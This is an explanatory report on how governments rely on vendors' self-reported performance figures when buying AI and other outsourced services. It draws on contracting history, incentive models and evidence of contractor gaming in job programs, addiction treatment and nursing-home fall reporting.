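# When AI Vendors Grade Their Own Systems: Evidence from Government Contract Monitoring

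## How governments buy AI and why the seller often measures it

Governments buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, and the company that sold a system often measures how well it works once it is running. For decades, public bodies have also paid outside firms to clean buildings, maintain aircraft and find jobs for people on welfare, and have relied partly on those firms' own records to learn how the work was going. That experience is the closest precedent for judging the performance figures that now come with AI systems.

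A benefits agency might pay a company to check documents automatically. The company's system reads applicants' pay slips and bank statements, and caseworkers use the readings to decide who qualifies. Each month the company reports an accuracy figure to the agency, say 97 percent. Suppose 40,000 documents came in that month, the system handed 4,000 difficult ones back to caseworkers, and the company calculated accuracy on the other 36,000. The system then read 34,920 documents correctly, which is 97 percent of those it finished but about 87 percent of those it received. Both percentages are correct, but they depend on someone having worked out the right reading of each document. Evaluators call the best available record of these answers the ground truth. If the company's own staff compiled that record, or compiled it only for easy documents, the agency might still see 97 percent.

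The numbers in this example are invented, but governments do make this kind of purchase. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for instance, uses AI to assess veterans' benefits claims. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined this purchase and 12 others. In a purchase like this, the company is the vendor and the agency is the public buyer, which pays for the system and is responsible for its use. Firms that sell other outsourced services are usually called contractors. The 97 percent figure is a self-reported metric, a performance figure that the seller collects, calculates or supplies about its own service.

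### Paying for results

A government can pay a contractor for what goes into a service, such as hours and materials, or for what comes out of it. *Results-Driven Contracting*, from the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab, points out that contracts that pay by the hour or reimburse costs give the contractor no incentive to control spending. The buyer therefore has to monitor the work itself. In performance-based contracting, the buyer specifies the results it wants, ties payment, renewal or penalties to measured results, and leaves the method to the contractor.

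US Army engineers may have bought work this way as early as the 1870s, according to Gordon's guide for city and county managers, *Performance-Based Contracting* (2001). Mansfield and Snider trace the first federal policy statement to a 1980 pamphlet from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House. In a 1991 policy letter, the office defined the approach as "structuring all aspects of an acquisition around the purpose of the work" rather than how the work is done.

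The same office collected examples of this approach in *A Guide to Best Practices for Performance-Based Service Contracting* (1998), since rescinded. An agency should require a contractor to keep grass between two and three inches high rather than to mow it weekly. A taxi contract might require pickup within five minutes of the agreed time, allow the taxi to miss that standard on 5 percent of trips, and cut the price if it missed more. A Navy aircraft maintenance contract set its price on the assumption that 75 percent of aircraft would be ready for training. If only 60 percent were ready, four-fifths of the target, the contractor lost a fifth of the price. Besides the standard and the payment formula, each contract needed a quality assurance plan setting out how the government would check performance.

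Officials had fairly sensible reasons for expecting such contracts to need less day-to-day supervision. A buyer that pays for short grass doesn't need to count mowing hours or approve the mower. A contractor that loses money on bad work has its own reason to catch mistakes. For recurring tasks, inspectors could check a random sample, and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy advised agencies to inspect less where results stayed good. The federal workforce had also shrunk during the 1990s, and *Making Performance-Based Contracting Perform* (Martin 2002) presented the method as a possible response to an expected decline in the size and experience of procurement staff.

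A federal pilot seemed to support this. Fifteen agencies converted 26 contracts, worth an estimated $585 million, and reported that prices fell by 15 percent on average while satisfaction with the work rose by 18 percent. Martin adds that financial audits fell by 93 percent. These figures deserve some caution because they came from agencies that had pledged to adopt the method. Some of the contracts also moved from cost reimbursement to a fixed price at the same time, which by itself would remove one reason for auditing costs, so the drop in audits does not show that contractors needed less auditing. The office's own guide also describes a failure in which one agency applied the method only to the fee portion of several large contracts, and GAO found that it paid much higher fees for no better performance.

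This scheme depends on the government being able to verify that the contractor achieved what it is being paid for, which Gordon makes an explicit condition. Grass height can be checked with a ruler. Energy savings can be checked against the utility bill, which the contractor doesn't write, although someone still has to estimate what the bill would otherwise have been. When savings at the University of Tennessee at Martin fell short of a guaranteed $446,000, the contractor had to pay the difference. The 1998 guide even allowed customer complaints as a main method of checking services such as dining halls, where people reliably complain about bad food. But a benefits applicant whose pay slip the system misread may see only a refusal, and has no way of knowing that a machine caused it.

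Officials also did not fully agree on what "result" meant. Martin compared the federal definitions and found that the procurement policy office emphasized outputs and quality, the Defense Department emphasized outcomes, and the general purchasing regulation emphasized quality and outcomes. For the document checker, an output is a processed document, quality is a correct reading, and an outcome is a family that gets the right benefit on time. The vendor can count outputs on its own and can estimate quality if it has the correct readings to compare against, but it may never see the outcome.

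According to GAO, the White House budget office strongly encouraged agencies in April 2025 to use performance-based techniques when they buy AI systems. The source of the performance figures matters more under these contracts than under contracts that pay by the hour.

### Principals, agents and who knows what

Economists describe these arrangements in terms of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. When a homeowner hires a roofer, the homeowner is the principal and the roofer is the agent. The homeowner wants a roof that lasts, the roofer wants to finish by Friday, and only the roofer has seen what is under the tiles. Economists use the term information asymmetry when the seller knows more than the buyer about how good the service is.

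The gap in knowledge between buyer and seller matters before the sale, when the buyer cannot easily tell a good seller from a poor one, and afterward, when the buyer cannot see how much care the seller takes. Both problems can arise even when the seller is honest. For example, a vendor may sincerely believe an accuracy figure that it measured on cleaner documents than the ones the agency's applicants send in.

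Paying for results is supposed to make the information asymmetry matter less, because the agency no longer needs to know how hard the vendor worked. But if the agency learns about the results only from the vendor's report, it cannot observe them directly any more than it could observe the vendor's effort.

The buyer also knows things that the vendor may not. A benefits agency, for example, knows which decisions applicants appealed and which ones it reversed. GAO reports that staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a vendor's model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to distinguish between different types of dwellings, and told the vendor. In cases like these, a trustworthy accuracy figure requires both the vendor's knowledge of the system and the buyer's knowledge of the cases, and whoever combines them makes most of the choices that determine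 the figure.

### Where the vendor grades itself

Federal purchases have pre-award, award and post-award phases. Before award, the agency works out what it needs, plans the purchase and writes a solicitation inviting offers. During award, it compares the offers, negotiates prices and picks a winner. After award, it oversees the vendor's performance, administers the contract and closes it. A vendor can grade itself at three points in this process.

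The vendor first measures its system to win the sale. The document-checking company might present a demonstration, a score on a standard test and an accuracy rate from another customer. All of these may be accurate but based on different documents, a different version of the system or a different definition of an error from those the agency will use. The agency can run its own trial before signing, but otherwise it has to rely mostly on the vendor's account.

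While the system runs, the vendor grades itself again in its regular performance reports. It may choose the sample, supply the ground truth and calculate the result, as in the 97 percent example. Some of this self-reporting is routine in outsourcing. The Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab recommends that contract managers regularly review outcome data from administrative files together with implementation data from the contractor. The administrative files give the buyer a check on the contractor's data, and a buyer without them would have to rely on the contractor's data alone.

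The remaining point comes when something changes or goes wrong. A vendor may install a new version of its model, or discover that the system misread statements from one bank for six weeks. Performance can also drift, meaning that it shifts over time because the cases or the system have changed. This could happen if a large employer redesigned its pay slips. The agency hears about any of this from the vendor only if the vendor notices the problem, judges it worth reporting and reports it. If a month passes without a notice, there may have been no failures, or nobody may have looked for them.

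Vendors can also use what happens late in one contract to help sell the next. In January 2023 VA retired an AI tool meant to detect signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, because officials judged that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. GAO found that they recorded no lessons from it, although VA has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. When a buyer does not record its experience, the next buyer has less evidence for checking a vendor's claims.

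### How AI purchases move measurement toward the vendor

US federal agencies' obligations for AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, according to Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The Defense Department accounts for nearly 99 percent of what the 2026 contracts could eventually be worth, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to AI spending by benefits offices. Inventories of AI uses give a wider view, though agencies compile their own and not very consistently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025. Most entries give no details about who developed the system. Among the fully deployed uses with those details, contractors were involved in 72 percent.

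The best evidence on how agencies buy AI is GAO's review of 44 contracts and agreements for the 13 AI purchases it examined at four agencies. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so their proportions do not represent the whole government.

Most of those contracts were for services. The agency pays the vendor to keep providing AI capabilities and outputs, often by licensing software that the vendor hosts, rather than buying a finished program and running it. GAO considers this often the better choice because AI needs continuing assessment. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems said the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, testing the model alone would miss much of what the agency pays for.

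A service arrangement also tends to leave the evidence with the vendor. When the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor also holds the logs of inputs, outputs and model versions, and the agency may see only the outputs. The agency cannot rerun last month's documents through last month's model unless the vendor has kept that model and allows the rerun. Commercial developers update their models continually, so an accuracy figure may describe a version that the agency no longer uses. Contract terms can change much of this, but agencies do not always secure them. FEMA, for example, could not share the damage model's outputs with federal and state partners because it had not obtained certain data rights.

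Pricing can have the same effect. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, reached a 27-month agreement with OpenAI for discounted, consumption-based access to ChatGPT, as Jamison (2026) reported in *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*. Charging by consumption requires counting how much agencies use the system, but not how often its answers are right, so quality may go unmeasured unless someone arranges to measure it separately.

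Some AI purchases start with what the vendor has to offer. GSA bought software for tracking building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Buying this way gets agencies new capabilities sooner, but according to GAO, the contract may contain no terms written for AI, which raises the risk of unexpected expense and drift. There may also be no agreed standard for judging the chatbot's performance.

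An agency can end up in the same position with its own project. Maven is a Defense Department program that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery. The department wanted the capability quickly, so it first funded the program without well-defined requirements. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables and are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

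### Vendor, buyer and third-party tests

The vendor, the agency or a third party can test an AI system. In the benefits example, the vendor grades itself when it selects the documents, decides the correct readings and calculates the score. The agency tests the system when its own staff draw documents from its files, have caseworkers establish the correct readings without seeing the system's answers, and compare those readings with the answers. GSA does something similar for USAi, its platform for chatbots and other AI models, by running leading models through its own set of tests over time. A third party, such as an audit office, a university group or a testing company, can carry out the same steps. Martin's examples of outsourcing include a contract in DeKalb County, Georgia, that used an independent third party for monitoring.

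In practice, these categories overlap. An agency may draw the sample and then ask the vendor to supply the correct answers. It may hire a testing company that can reach the system only through an account the vendor set up for the test. A vendor may commission a laboratory, approve the test plan and publish the report only if it likes the score. A third party runs that last test, but the evaluation is not independent in the strict sense. Strict independence requires that the vendor not control the design, data or publication, and that the evaluator's income not depend on the vendor's approval.

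## Why paying for measured results can leave quality behind

Even a fully independent evaluator can report only on the parts of a service that someone has chosen to measure. A job-placement contract may track how many people find work but not whether the jobs last. A prison contract may specify beds and meals but not how well guards must handle a fight. Economists call aspects of quality noncontractible when they matter but can't be written into a contract precisely enough to enforce. Two models from the 1990s explain why these aspects can suffer when a government pays for measured results, or when a contractor keeps any money it saves.

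### Paying for one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage, when standard theory predicted that employers would tie pay to output wherever they could measure it. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and that rewarding one changes how much attention the worker gives to the others. They pointed to the dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect creative thinking and writing.

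A simple version of the model has two tasks. The worker spends effort t₁ on a task that the employer can measure and t₂ on one that it can't, and receives a fixed sum plus α dollars for each unit of measured output. The personal cost of this effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an hour of either task is equally tiring. Leaving aside the fixed sum, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

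αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra hour on the measured task earns the worker α, while an extra hour on the unmeasured task is just as tiring and earns nothing. If α is positive, the worker therefore shifts effort toward the measured task, and in this simplified model shifts all of it. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the day as the employer asks, provided they are willing to do a reasonable day's work for a fixed wage.

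The employer, for its part, wants the α that maximizes the combined gain to both sides:

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

Here B is the value of both tasks to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in measured output. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income depend on luck. In older models with a single task, the employer weighed extra effort only against this risk. When there is also an unmeasured task, a bonus has a further cost, because B falls when t₂ falls. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best bonus can be zero even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output and the worker responds strongly to money.

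The figures can mislead. Suppose a job counselor spends 20 hours a week placing people in jobs and 20 hours checking that the jobs suit them, and the value of the week's work is the product of those two numbers, 400. A bonus for placements leads the counselor to spend 30 hours on placing and 10 on checking. Time spent on placements rises by half, but the value of the week's work falls to 300.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested that an employer could group the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the remaining tasks into another with weak ones. A government could pay a contractor by results for the measurable work and keep the rest in-house. But this only works if the tasks can be separated, and it is hard to separate finding someone a job from checking whether the job suits them.

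### Keeping what the contractor saves

A fixed price is a poorer remedy for a firm than a fixed wage is for an employee, because the firm keeps whatever it doesn't spend. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem, with prisons as its main example. A government and a contractor agree on a basic service and a price. The contractor can then look for ways to run the prison more cheaply, such as hiring fewer or cheaper guards, and for ways to run it better. The contract is vague enough to allow both kinds of change.

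The contractor puts e dollars' worth of effort into finding savings. This lowers its running costs by c(e), but also lowers service quality by an amount worth b(e) to the public. One more dollar of effort adds c′(e) to the savings and b′(e) to the harm. Savings become harder to find as effort rises, so c′(e) falls.

For society as a whole, the contractor should stop when one more dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar after subtracting the harm:

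c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor keeps the saving and pays for the effort, but the public bears the harm. The contractor therefore stops when

c′(e) = 1

The contractor's condition leaves out the harm, and c′(e) falls as effort rises, so the contractor puts more effort into cutting costs than is socially best.

Suppose that effort e saves c(e) = 20√e and does b(e) = e of harm to quality, all in thousands of dollars. Another $1,000 of effort then saves 10/√e thousand dollars and does $1,000 of harm. The contractor stops where the extra saving equals the cost of the extra effort, 10/√e = 1, which gives e = 100. It spends $100,000 to save $200,000 and gains $100,000, but the public loses $100,000 worth of quality, so society gains nothing overall. The best stopping point for society is where the extra saving minus the extra harm equals the cost of the extra effort, 10/√e − 1 = 1, which gives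 e = 25. That $25,000 of effort saves $100,000 and does $25,000 of harm, for a net gain of $50,000.

A public prison has a different weakness. Its manager needs the government's approval for any change, and the two bargain over the gain and split it. The government can also replace the manager and still use some of the manager's ideas. If λ is the share of the gain that the government would lose by doing so, the manager receives λ/2 of the gain and stops where

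(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1

This manager takes the harm into account but has little reason to look for savings. When λ is one half, the manager in the example puts in only $4,000 of effort, for a net gain of $32,000.

The contractor also has a stronger incentive than the manager to improve quality, although a weaker one than would be ideal. It must persuade the government to pay for each improvement, and bargaining leaves it with half the gain. If i is the effort spent on improvements and β(i) is their value after production costs, the best level satisfies β′(i) = 1, the contractor's satisfies ½β′(i) = 1 and the manager's satisfies (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. Setting β(i) = 20√i gives these net gains, in thousands of dollars:

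| | From cutting costs | From improving quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Private contractor | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Public manager | 32 | 44 | 76 |

The contractor and the manager are almost even here. If cost cutting did half as much harm, the contractor would lead by about 125 to 81. In Hart and colleagues' model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. The case for keeping a service public is strongest when cost cutting does a lot of harm and either improvements matter little or public employees have good incentives to make them.

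The model assumes that the government and the contractor can both see how good the service is, but that neither can prove it to an outsider such as a court. A buyer with excellent inspectors might therefore know exactly how far quality had fallen and still be unable to enforce anything. An inspector's findings can help with enforcement only if they are the kind of thing a contract can refer to.

Some real contracts have gone much as the model predicts. Epstein (2013), in *Contract Theory and the Failures of Public-Private Contracting*, describes private halfway houses in New Jersey that charged half of what a state prison costs per inmate, skimped on security and regularly lost inmates to escape. Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.34 billion contract to administer public benefits, expecting to save $500 million. The deal collapsed in 2009, and beneficiaries alleged in court that IBM had wrongly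 denied them Medicaid. Epstein chose these cases because they failed, so they don't show how often such contracts fail. They do suggest that the model is too optimistic about governments, since it assumes a buyer that cares fully about quality. Epstein argues that budget pressure pushes governments to accept the lowest bid, especially when the people receiving the service are prisoners or the poor, who have little political power.

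In the benefits agency example, an accuracy figure also misses parts of how well the automatic document checker works. Suppose that 1,800 of the 36,000 documents it finished were handwritten pay slips, mostly from farm workers and cleaners, and that half of its 1,080 errors were on these. It would have misread 30 percent of the handwritten slips and under 2 percent of everything else, but the vendor would still report 97 percent accuracy. The figure also leaves out caseworkers' time. If each error took 20 minutes to find and fix, the month's errors would take 360 hours of staff time, which the agency pays for. A vendor with a bonus for overall accuracy may earn the most by improving results on common printed slips, and a vendor on a fixed price can save money by dropping the people who used to check handwritten ones. The agency could write error rates for each type of document and a limit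 on correction time into the contract, but only if someone thought of them beforehand.

### Job training and placement

Job programs are a natural place to look for these effects because placements are easier to measure than people's long-term prospects. The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded local agencies to train poor and unemployed people, and rewarded the agencies partly on measured results. *The Performance of Performance-Based Contracting in Human Services* (Jiahuan Lu, 2014) collected evaluations of this program and similar ones. Heinrich's 1999 study of the program in Chicago found only a weak correlation between its performance measures and its goals, and that measuring cost per placement had bad implications for service quality. A 2003 nationwide study by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that short-term measures had a weak and sometimes perverse relationship with long-term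 effects.

Agencies also had some choice over when to report a trainee's result, because they recorded whether the trainee had a job on the day they formally closed the trainee's file. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies used this choice to increase their awards. They could keep a jobless trainee's file open in the hope that the person would find work, or close a batch of unsuccessful files at the end of a year when doing so would no longer reduce their awards. The yearly total could therefore be flattering even if every entry was true. Courty and Marschke also found signs that this behavior reduced what trainees gained from the program.

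This is gaming, which means improving the measured figure without improving the service it is supposed to represent. Contractors can also game a measure by choosing easy clients. A contractor that recruits people who would soon have found work anyway gets a high placement rate but adds very little. If it can't choose its clients, it can still spend its time on the promising ones and neglect the others. In a study included in Jiahuan Lu's collection, Dias and Maynard-Moody followed workers at a for-profit company that ran a welfare-to-work program. The easiest way to meet the contract's goals and make a profit was to spend as little time and effort as possible on each client. This evidence comes from a single company, but it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

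When the United Kingdom started the Work Programme in 2011, it paid contractors mainly for getting people into lasting work. To discourage contractors from neglecting people who were harder to place, it offered more for groups it judged to be in that position. In 2014 the National Audit Office reported that contractors planned to spend about half as much on each participant in the harder-to-help groups as they had proposed in their bids. A higher fee for a group helps only if it covers the extra cost of placing its members, and even then contractors can favor the easier cases within the group.

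However, gaming doesn't necessarily eliminate the benefits of paying for results. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith judged the efficiency gains or losses from gaming in the US program to be small. Koning and Heinrich found in 2013 that contractors in a Dutch welfare-to-work program gamed the system, but that this had little impact on outcomes. Paying for results there got more people into jobs but did not make the jobs last longer.

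### Maine's treatment contracts

Researchers have studied Maine's contracts for alcohol and drug treatment especially closely. In the early 1990s the state began reviewing each provider's results every year, and those results could change the provider's contract for the following year. The results came from forms that the provider's own clinicians filled in when a client arrived and left. In 1997 Commons, McGuire and Riordan compared clients before and after the reviews began and found better outcomes afterward, including more abstinence and fewer problems at work. Their comparison relied on the same forms the state was using to judge providers.

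Mingshan Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, developed a method for splitting reported improvement into real improvement and changes in reporting. It treats a client's true improvement as a hidden quantity that affects several measures. At least one of these must be objective, meaning that clinicians can't change it by filling in a form differently. Suppose reported abstinence rises by ten percentage points after the new contract, but the objective measure improves only as much as it normally would with a four-point rise. The method would then attribute the other six points to gaming. Lu found gaming in Maine, and the finding held up in most checks that varied the assumptions. The method suits a buyer with limited resources because it needs neither a monitoring system nor a perfect record of true outcomes, but it depends on the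 contractor being unable to manipulate the objective measure.

In *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment*, Lu and Ma (2006) made a more direct comparison, checking clinicians' reports to the state against clients' medical records for about 700 episodes of alcohol treatment from 1990 to 1995. Misreporting tended to overstate how much clients drank when treatment began and understate it when treatment ended, both of which make the treatment look more effective.

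Shen (2003) examined whether Maine's providers had also changed whom they treated. The contracts covered clients whose treatment was paid for by the state's substance abuse office, and Shen compared them with Medicaid clients in outpatient programs. Between fiscal years 1991 and 1995, the share of clients with the most severe problems fell by 7 percent among the office's clients and rose by 2 percent among Medicaid clients. After Shen controlled for other differences between clients, the contracts still significantly reduced the share of severe clients. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study would provide, since a general change in Maine's drug problems should have affected both groups.

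Having fewer severe cases in outpatient programs might still be a good outcome if those clients had moved to more intensive treatment. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance‐based contracting*, found some support for this. Under the contracts, providers referred more clients elsewhere, and the intensity of treatment matched the severity of illness better. The estimated increase in "dumping", in which providers pass a client along without treating the person, was too small to distinguish from chance. Shen's result shows that the contracts changed who received outpatient care, but some of the clients who left outpatient programs may have been better off.

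Maine later redesigned the scheme, with base payments, bonuses, penalties and quarterly reviews. Brucker and Stewart (2011), in *Performance-based contracting within a state substance abuse treatment system*, examined 9,128 admissions and found no significant difference in how quickly clients got access to treatment between agencies with and without the contracts. A 2018 evaluation found no improvement in clients' care and no sign that providers were selecting easier clients. The state seems to have stopped providers from selecting easier clients without getting the improvement it was paying for.

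More recent evidence of client selection comes from kidney care. Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, ties dialysis centers' payments to quality scores and changes the scoring criteria from year to year. In *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, Bertuzzi, Eliason and colleagues used these changes to separate better care from the dropping of patients. A patient who would lower a center's score was 14.3 to 71.5 percent more likely to switch centers, and where these patients went often suggested that they had not wanted to move. Under certain conditions, the centers also made more effort to improve care. Because the same payment can produce both responses, a buyer can't tell from a rising score alone which one it is getting.

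### Where paying for results has worked

*Toward a Culture of Consequences*, a 2010 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, compares nine systems that tie incentives to measured performance in child care, education, health care, public health emergency preparedness and transportation. Some were regulations or grants rather than contracts, and few had been rigorously evaluated. In education, test scores rose, but it was unclear how much of the rise came from learning and how much from teaching to the test. In health care, small payments brought modest improvements in quality. In transportation, large incentives sometimes led to creative solutions and sometimes to lobbying over the rules.

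RAND concluded that systems that tie incentives to measured results can work when people share the goal, the measure is clear and easy to observe, and the incentive is large enough to matter to someone who controls the result. These systems also need adequate resources and few competing demands. These conditions are rarely all met at once. Highway construction comes fairly close when a government rewards or penalizes a contractor based on the completion date, because anyone can see whether the road is open and the contractor controls much of the schedule. But the date doesn't show how long the road surface will last, so someone still has to test it.

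Jiahuan Lu studied an Indiana program that helps people with disabilities find work and had switched from paying a fee for each service to paying for results. Lu compared employment outcomes under the two arrangements, using a control group, matching clients with similar characteristics and tracking changes over time. This is a better design than the before-and-after comparisons in much of the earlier research. The comparison, together with interviews of counselors and contractors, favored paying for results. Lu still warned against exaggerating the benefits, because some aspects of the service might not improve.

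Delaware had more success with addiction treatment than Maine did. It offered outpatient programs financial incentives to use more of their capacity, keep clients participating and get them to complete treatment. According to the studies Jiahuan Lu collected, average capacity use rose from 54 to 95 percent, and the share of clients who met the participation requirement rose from 53 to 70 percent. Waiting times fell by 13 days, and the average stay in treatment grew by 22 days.

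In *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, Carlo, Benson and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed 27 articles on 17 US payment schemes for mental health and addiction care, including Maine's and Delaware's. They note that Delaware's patients seem to have become more severely ill while the figures improved, which is the opposite of what client selection would produce. Evaluators found significant improvements in how providers delivered care in 12 of the 15 cases where they looked. They evaluated clinical outcomes in only five schemes and found an improvement in three. They checked for gaming or client selection in just eight of the 17 schemes, so some of the apparent successes may partly reflect one or the other.

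The review included one large randomized trial, which tested paying therapists to deliver an established treatment to adolescents with addiction problems. The payments made therapists more likely to demonstrate competence in the treatment and patients more likely to receive the intended amount of it. They did not change the share of patients in remission, although patients who received the intended amount later spent more days abstinent. In community clinics in Washington State, paying for quality led to more timely follow-up of patients with depression, and their symptoms improved faster. The payments changed the measured behavior in both cases, but patients benefited more clearly where that behavior was closely connected to recovery.

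A later Delaware contract shows that a provider can improve on a measure while rarely achieving the result the buyer wants. In 2008 the state began rewarding its only detoxification provider for getting frequent patients into further treatment afterward. The share who entered treatment rose, but only 8 percent of these treatment episodes lasted as long as the state intended, which for most patients was 60 days of outpatient care or 30 days in a residential program.

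### What can hold gaming back

Contractors usually want to win the next contract, which gives them a reason to protect aspects of quality that the current contract doesn't specify. This argument fits the model of Hart and colleagues quite well. A government that can see a prison has become dangerous may be able to decline to renew the contract even when it couldn't win a lawsuit. Hart and colleagues also showed that competition can remove the problem in an extreme case, where customers judge quality for themselves and buy directly from competing suppliers. Each supplier then loses income when its quality falls, so it takes the harm into account.

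Epstein points out that few companies can run a prison or administer a state's Medicaid program, so a dissatisfied government may have no one to switch to. The government also has to form its own view of quality, because the prospect of repeat business restrains gaming only to the extent that renewal depends on something besides the contractor's figures. Maine's first contracts used future business as the incentive, and providers gamed the reports it depended on. Heinrich and Choi found in 2007 that welfare contractors in Wisconsin responded to whichever performance measures affected later funding.

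The buyer and contractor could also cooperate more closely through relational contracting, which relies on trust, shared values and regular contact alongside the written terms. Jiahuan Lu argues that a buyer can specify and supervise the contractor's actions if it knows which ones lead to good results, and can pay for results if it can measure them. Where it can do neither, as in much human-services work, formal controls are of little use and the buyer may have to rely on informal ones. Lu recommends combining relational contracting with performance pay. This seems sensible, but the Indiana study compared two ways of paying contractors and didn't test what a closer relationship would add.

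Better measures can also reduce gaming. A buyer can adjust for how difficult each client is, follow outcomes for longer and drop measures that contractors have learned to exploit. In the prison example, a contract that counted fights and staff turnover could penalize some of the harm from cost cutting. But new measures can also cause problems. Philadelphia tied payments for residential mental health programs to how full they were, and average occupancy rose to around 95 percent. Evaluators were concerned that the target might discourage programs from moving residents on to other housing.

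Buyers often learn about such effects only by using a measure and watching what contractors do. Heinrich and Marschke, quoted by Jiahuan Lu, argue that before an incentive starts, its designers usually don't fully understand the distortions it will cause. Philadelphia took six years to move from paying fees to paying for performance, and by the end it was still changing the measures.

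## How accurate contractors' reports about themselves have been

Lu and Ma could measure misreporting in Maine because they had two separate records of each client's treatment. Public buyers seldom have two such records of the services they pay for. When they do, an auditor can check the accuracy of the contractor's figures instead of guessing it from the contractor's incentives.

With two records of the same events, an auditor can count the events that the contractor left out or changed and divide by the total. Other evidence is harder to interpret, since a complaint concerns one case and doesn't show how common the problem is, and a suspicious pattern, such as scores that climb every year, may have an honest explanation. The second record should come from someone who gains nothing from the contractor's score, and the auditor has to start from that record. Sanghavi and Chen (2023) point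 out in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* that earlier government checks on US nursing homes relied heavily on the homes' own assessments as a starting point, so they missed events that a home had never reported.

### Falls in nursing homes

Medicare and Medicaid, a public insurance program for people with low incomes, pay for much of the care in US nursing homes, most of which are private. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of both programs, gives each home one to five stars and publishes the ratings on its Care Compare website. The rating combines inspection results, staffing levels and quality measures, and CMS calculates many of those measures from assessments that the home's own staff fill in. A home is therefore much like a contractor reporting to a public buyer. The parallel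 isn't exact, because CMS certifies homes that meet its standards instead of choosing one by competitive bidding, and residents or their families decide where to go.

One measure is the share of nursing home residents who have had a fall that caused a major injury, such as a broken bone. When a resident enters the hospital, the home must complete a discharge assessment within 14 days and record any such fall on it. The measure for long-stay residents counts toward the home's star rating, and from 2027 it will also affect what Medicare pays. A home that reports a fall therefore worsens its own score.

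*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, checked these reports against hospital bills. The office searched Medicare's hospital billing records from July 2022 through June 2023 for diagnosis codes that indicated a fall and a major injury. Hospitals fill in these codes to get paid and have no stake in a nursing home's star rating. For each patient, the office then looked for a nursing home discharge assessment dated within a day of the hospital admission, which established that the patient had been living in the home. It counted the fall as reported if staff had entered at least one fall with major injury on that assessment.

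The HHS Office of Inspector General found 42,236 falls, and nursing homes had left 18,369 of them, or 43 percent, off their assessments. For-profit homes omitted 45 percent, nonprofit homes 39 percent and government-owned homes 33 percent. The share omitted ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC. In a slightly larger set of 42,864 falls, which the office described in *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026), 1,911 residents died during the hospital stay that followed.

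Omissions on this scale make the published rates hard to interpret, because a home's published rate is roughly its true rate multiplied by the share of falls it reports. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that homes with the lowest published rates, up to 2 percent, had omitted almost two-thirds of the falls it identified, while homes with the highest rates, 5 percent or more, had omitted about one-third. If those shares held for all falls, a home with a published rate of 2 percent would have a true rate of about 6 percent, a home with a published rate of 5 percent would have a true rate of about 7.5 percent, and most of the apparent difference in safety would disappear. In one large New York home with five stars, 13 residents' falls led to hospital stays, and the home reported three of them. Its published rate was 1.3 percent, against a national average of 3.4 percent.

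Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since leaving out falls lowers any home's published rate. Sanghavi and Chen's data include hospital records of falls at each home, which can be compared with the published rates. Homes that reported few of their falls had about 1.2 fall hospitalizations per 100 long-stay residents, and homes that reported nearly all of them had 1.3, so the two groups were about equally safe by the hospital records. But the published fall rate averaged 2.6 percent in the first group and 3.7 percent in the second, which made the homes that reported honestly look worse.

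The inspector general did not determine why falls went unreported. Staff may not always have known how badly a resident was hurt, particularly if the resident never came back from the hospital. This would fit the finding that homes omitted 54 percent of falls among short-stay residents but 27 percent among long-stay ones. The long-stay figure matters more for the star ratings, so the overall figure of 43 percent probably overstates how much omissions distort them. But lack of knowledge can't explain most of the omissions that Sanghavi and Chen found, because they counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving the hospital, so its staff could have learned what had happened. Homes reported only 60 percent of the 98,669 such falls they found among long-stay residents from 2011 through 2017.

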